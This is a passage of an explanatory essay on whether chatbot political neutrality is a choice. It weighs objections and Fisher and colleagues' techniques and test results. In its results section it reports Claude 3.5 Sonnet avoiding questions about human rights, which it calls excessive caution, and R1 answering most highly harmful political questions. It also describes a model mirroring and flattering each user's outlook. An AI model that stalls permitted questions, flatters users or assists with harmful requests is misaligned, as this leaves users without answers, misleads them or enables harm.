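Anthropic's published aims rely more on symmetry. The company wants Claude to treat opposing requests alike and not to sound conservative or liberal. On climate, both aims conflict with accuracy if taken literally. A model can't support essays for and against human-caused warming equally well unless it invents evidence for one or weakens the other, and a plain statement of the science may sound liberal in the United States. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's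 constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. A model with good character could resolve such conflicts sensibly, but outsiders would find its behavior harder to predict from the constitution.

### The argument and its objections

The argument that neutrality is a choice has three premises:

1. A modest amount of data can move a model to either side.
2. The same kinds of data and feedback made the model's default.
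3. No default exists that owes nothing to such decisions.

The conclusion is that a model's apparent neutrality is a choice.

The mirrored fine-tunes support the claim that models are easy to move. Training on two hundred answers about economics shifted GPT-4.1 left or right on subjects the answers never mentioned. But being movable doesn't make every position equally slanted, just as a scale that can be set to read too high or too low still has a correct setting. Someone defending the argument could reply that a scale can be checked against a known weight, while politics has no equivalent. The reply works for abortion but not for climate, where positions can be checked against evidence.

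There is also good evidence that data and feedback shaped the defaults. OLMo's stances moved closer to its example answers during post-training, and Tam's Llama model became less partisan. Feedback also affects how a company's written rules work in practice. OpenAI used a model to rank answers by how well they followed its Model Spec. It acknowledged that the rule about requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could be read in ways that led to different rankings, and that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted the rule.

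However, the same process teaches a model that seven times eight is 56, and nobody calls that a political choice. An answer that comes from training can still be correct, so part of a political lean may follow from accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 disputed questions, 30 factual and 70 about values. The evidence favours the left's usual position on 20 of the factual questions and the right's on ten. If the chatbot gets every fact right and splits the value questions evenly, it gives 55 left-leaning answers and 45 right-leaning ones. To reach 50 of each, it would have to get five facts wrong or move five of its value answers to the right.

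Accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole lean. When Fulay and colleagues rewarded true statements, the resulting lean was strongest on labour unions, a subject on which views depend heavily on values. GPT-5.5's preference for a popular vote over the electoral college is also hard to derive from evidence alone. A developer who attributes the lean to accuracy should be able to show that it is concentrated on questions with factual answers.

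Fisher and colleagues make the fullest case that no default is free of such decisions. They argue that favouring political neutrality already means affirming values such as tolerance and civility, that moderate views are also a political position, and that taking no action favours the stronger side. They add that nobody can confirm that a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the decision-maker's intentions are hidden. Training data and raters may also be biased, and a model's answers vary by chance. If a chatbot sided with the left in half its conversations and with the right in the other half, it would be neutral on average even though every conversation was slanted.

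These points rule out some meanings of neutrality but not others. The point about moderates counts against defining neutrality as a central coordinate, but not against defining it as balance, since describing two opposing views is different from holding a view between them. A tester can still compare a model's answers to mirrored requests even if intentions are hidden. The point about tolerance is correct, but it only rules out neutrality toward people who reject tolerance, so a chatbot could still be neutral among parties that accept it. Similarly, when discussing alternative views, Fisher and colleagues grant that neutrality of justification, which means not basing political principles on the superiority of one idea of the good life, may be possible for people who accept the values it depends on.

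Another objection is that an unintended by-product is not a choice in the ordinary sense. News outlets that block AI companies' crawlers and developers who train on GPT-3.5's conversations may both affect later models' politics without meaning to. Thousands of people influence a model's default lean in such ways, perhaps without any of them having chosen it.

This defence works well for the first chatbots but less well for newer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements of political bias since 2025, and a company that measures a lean and releases the model anyway has at least decided to tolerate it. Its responsibility depends on how much control it has. The balanced copy of GPT-4.1 shifted a lot on the questionnaire but hardly at all in its written answers, so a developer may be unable to correct one kind of bias without disturbing something else. In that case, the developer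 has chosen a trade-off rather than a political side.

Some standards of fairness may be less arbitrary than others, even though people choose all of them. A court that draws jurors by lot chooses the method but not the jurors. A standard for chatbots is less arbitrary if people can agree to it before they know which side it will help, and if outsiders can check whether a company follows it. "Judge an invasion the same way whichever country invades" meets these conditions far better than "Present both sides except where our staff find one side offensive." Applying even a good standard takes judgement, because someone has to decide which requests count as mirror images and which questions count as factual. A sceptic can fairly say that this only moves the choice from the answers to the categories, but a company can publish its categories for outsiders to dispute.

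The argument therefore shows that developers could have produced different defaults and share responsibility for the ones they keep. That does not mean a claim to neutrality is always a cover for one party's position.

### Living without perfect neutrality

Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and conclude that developers should approximate it. They propose eight techniques for doing so. Four apply to single answers, three to one system's overall behaviour, and one to all the AI systems in use.

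| Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Can withhold vital information, such as a minority's legal rights |
| Avoidance | It gives related information without answering | Can confuse users or imply approval of the status quo |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Makes answers long and can make weak claims look credible |
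| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whoever asks | Rules out personal advice |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own outlook | Can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Some may be unsafe, and users face contradictory answers |

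Some of these stretch the word "neutrality" a long way. A model that agrees with everyone is impartial only in the sense that it flatters all sides equally. The formal definition of neutrality through diversity has a similar weakness. Fisher and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Var}\big(\{M_i(x)\}_{i=1}^{n}\big) > k$$

where $M_i(x)$ is the answer of model $i$ to question $x$, and $k$ is a threshold. Variance measures how far apart the answers are, not whether they balance. Suppose each answer gets a score from -10 (left) to +10 (right). Four models at -8, -6, -4 and -2 have a variance of 5, although all of them are on the left. Four models at -1, 0, 0 and +1 have a variance of only 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the left-wing group would pass and the balanced group would fail. A better definition would also require the average to be near the centre, which brings back the problem of where the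 centre is.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which of the single-answer techniques several older models used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o was also the classifier for these answers. Two people checked a small sample of the classifications, with 75% agreement. Like the Post's labels, these classifications don't show which view a model favours.

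The researchers had to choose a meaning of neutrality for each type of question. They based 48 questions on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that the right response was a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%, which the researchers describe as excessive caution. The criticism is fair for a question about torture. But the Declaration also includes a right to medical care, and political parties in the United States routinely disagree about how far governments should provide it.

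Defenders of balance want a standard of conduct that a model can meet in most conversations, which doesn't require perfect neutrality. OpenAI's 2025 document bases this standard on autonomy. It describes forming opinions as a core part of personal identity and states the assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Fisher and colleagues add that people can reasonably disagree and that it is hard to know which view is best. Claude Opus 4.8's results in the least restricted version of the Post's test suggest that a model can meet the standard, at least in its weaker form.

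People who put accuracy first worry that balance gives false claims credibility they don't deserve. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". They also note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, in which case giving them equal space would require a model to include more misinformation. In its 2025 document, OpenAI similarly warned against "false neutrality" on questions with no valid opposing perspective. It is difficult to decide which questions those are, especially when a dispute mixes facts with values.

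Putting the prevention of harm first is a separate position, and it can justify refusing a request that a model aiming for balance would fulfil. Fisher and colleagues asked the models they tested 30 highly harmful political questions that they thought the models should refuse. GPT-4o refused all of them, while R1 answered 83%. People agree more easily on what counts as harm when someone asks for help with violence than when someone expresses an offensive opinion, so this position needs a narrow definition of harm to avoid excluding one side's views.

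Others would let users choose a model's politics instead of setting a single neutral default. They argue that people often prefer models that reinforce their own views, that companies have free speech rights, and that ideas should compete. Fisher and colleagues trace the last point to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 defence of a marketplace of ideas. Gab's Arya is already openly conservative, and Rozado showed with his fine-tunes how cheaply one person can build a partisan model. However, most leading models lean the same way, so the marketplace is lopsided. Choice may also protect users less than it seems to. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

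Fisher and colleagues propose a Political Nutrition Label, modelled on food labels, to help inform this choice. It would describe a model's leanings separately on dimensions such as economic and social policy, and list possible sources of those leanings, such as the training data and the people who rated the model's answers. Different countries would need different labels, because a position that counts as moderate in one may be partisan in another. Fisher and colleagues leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what the label includes.
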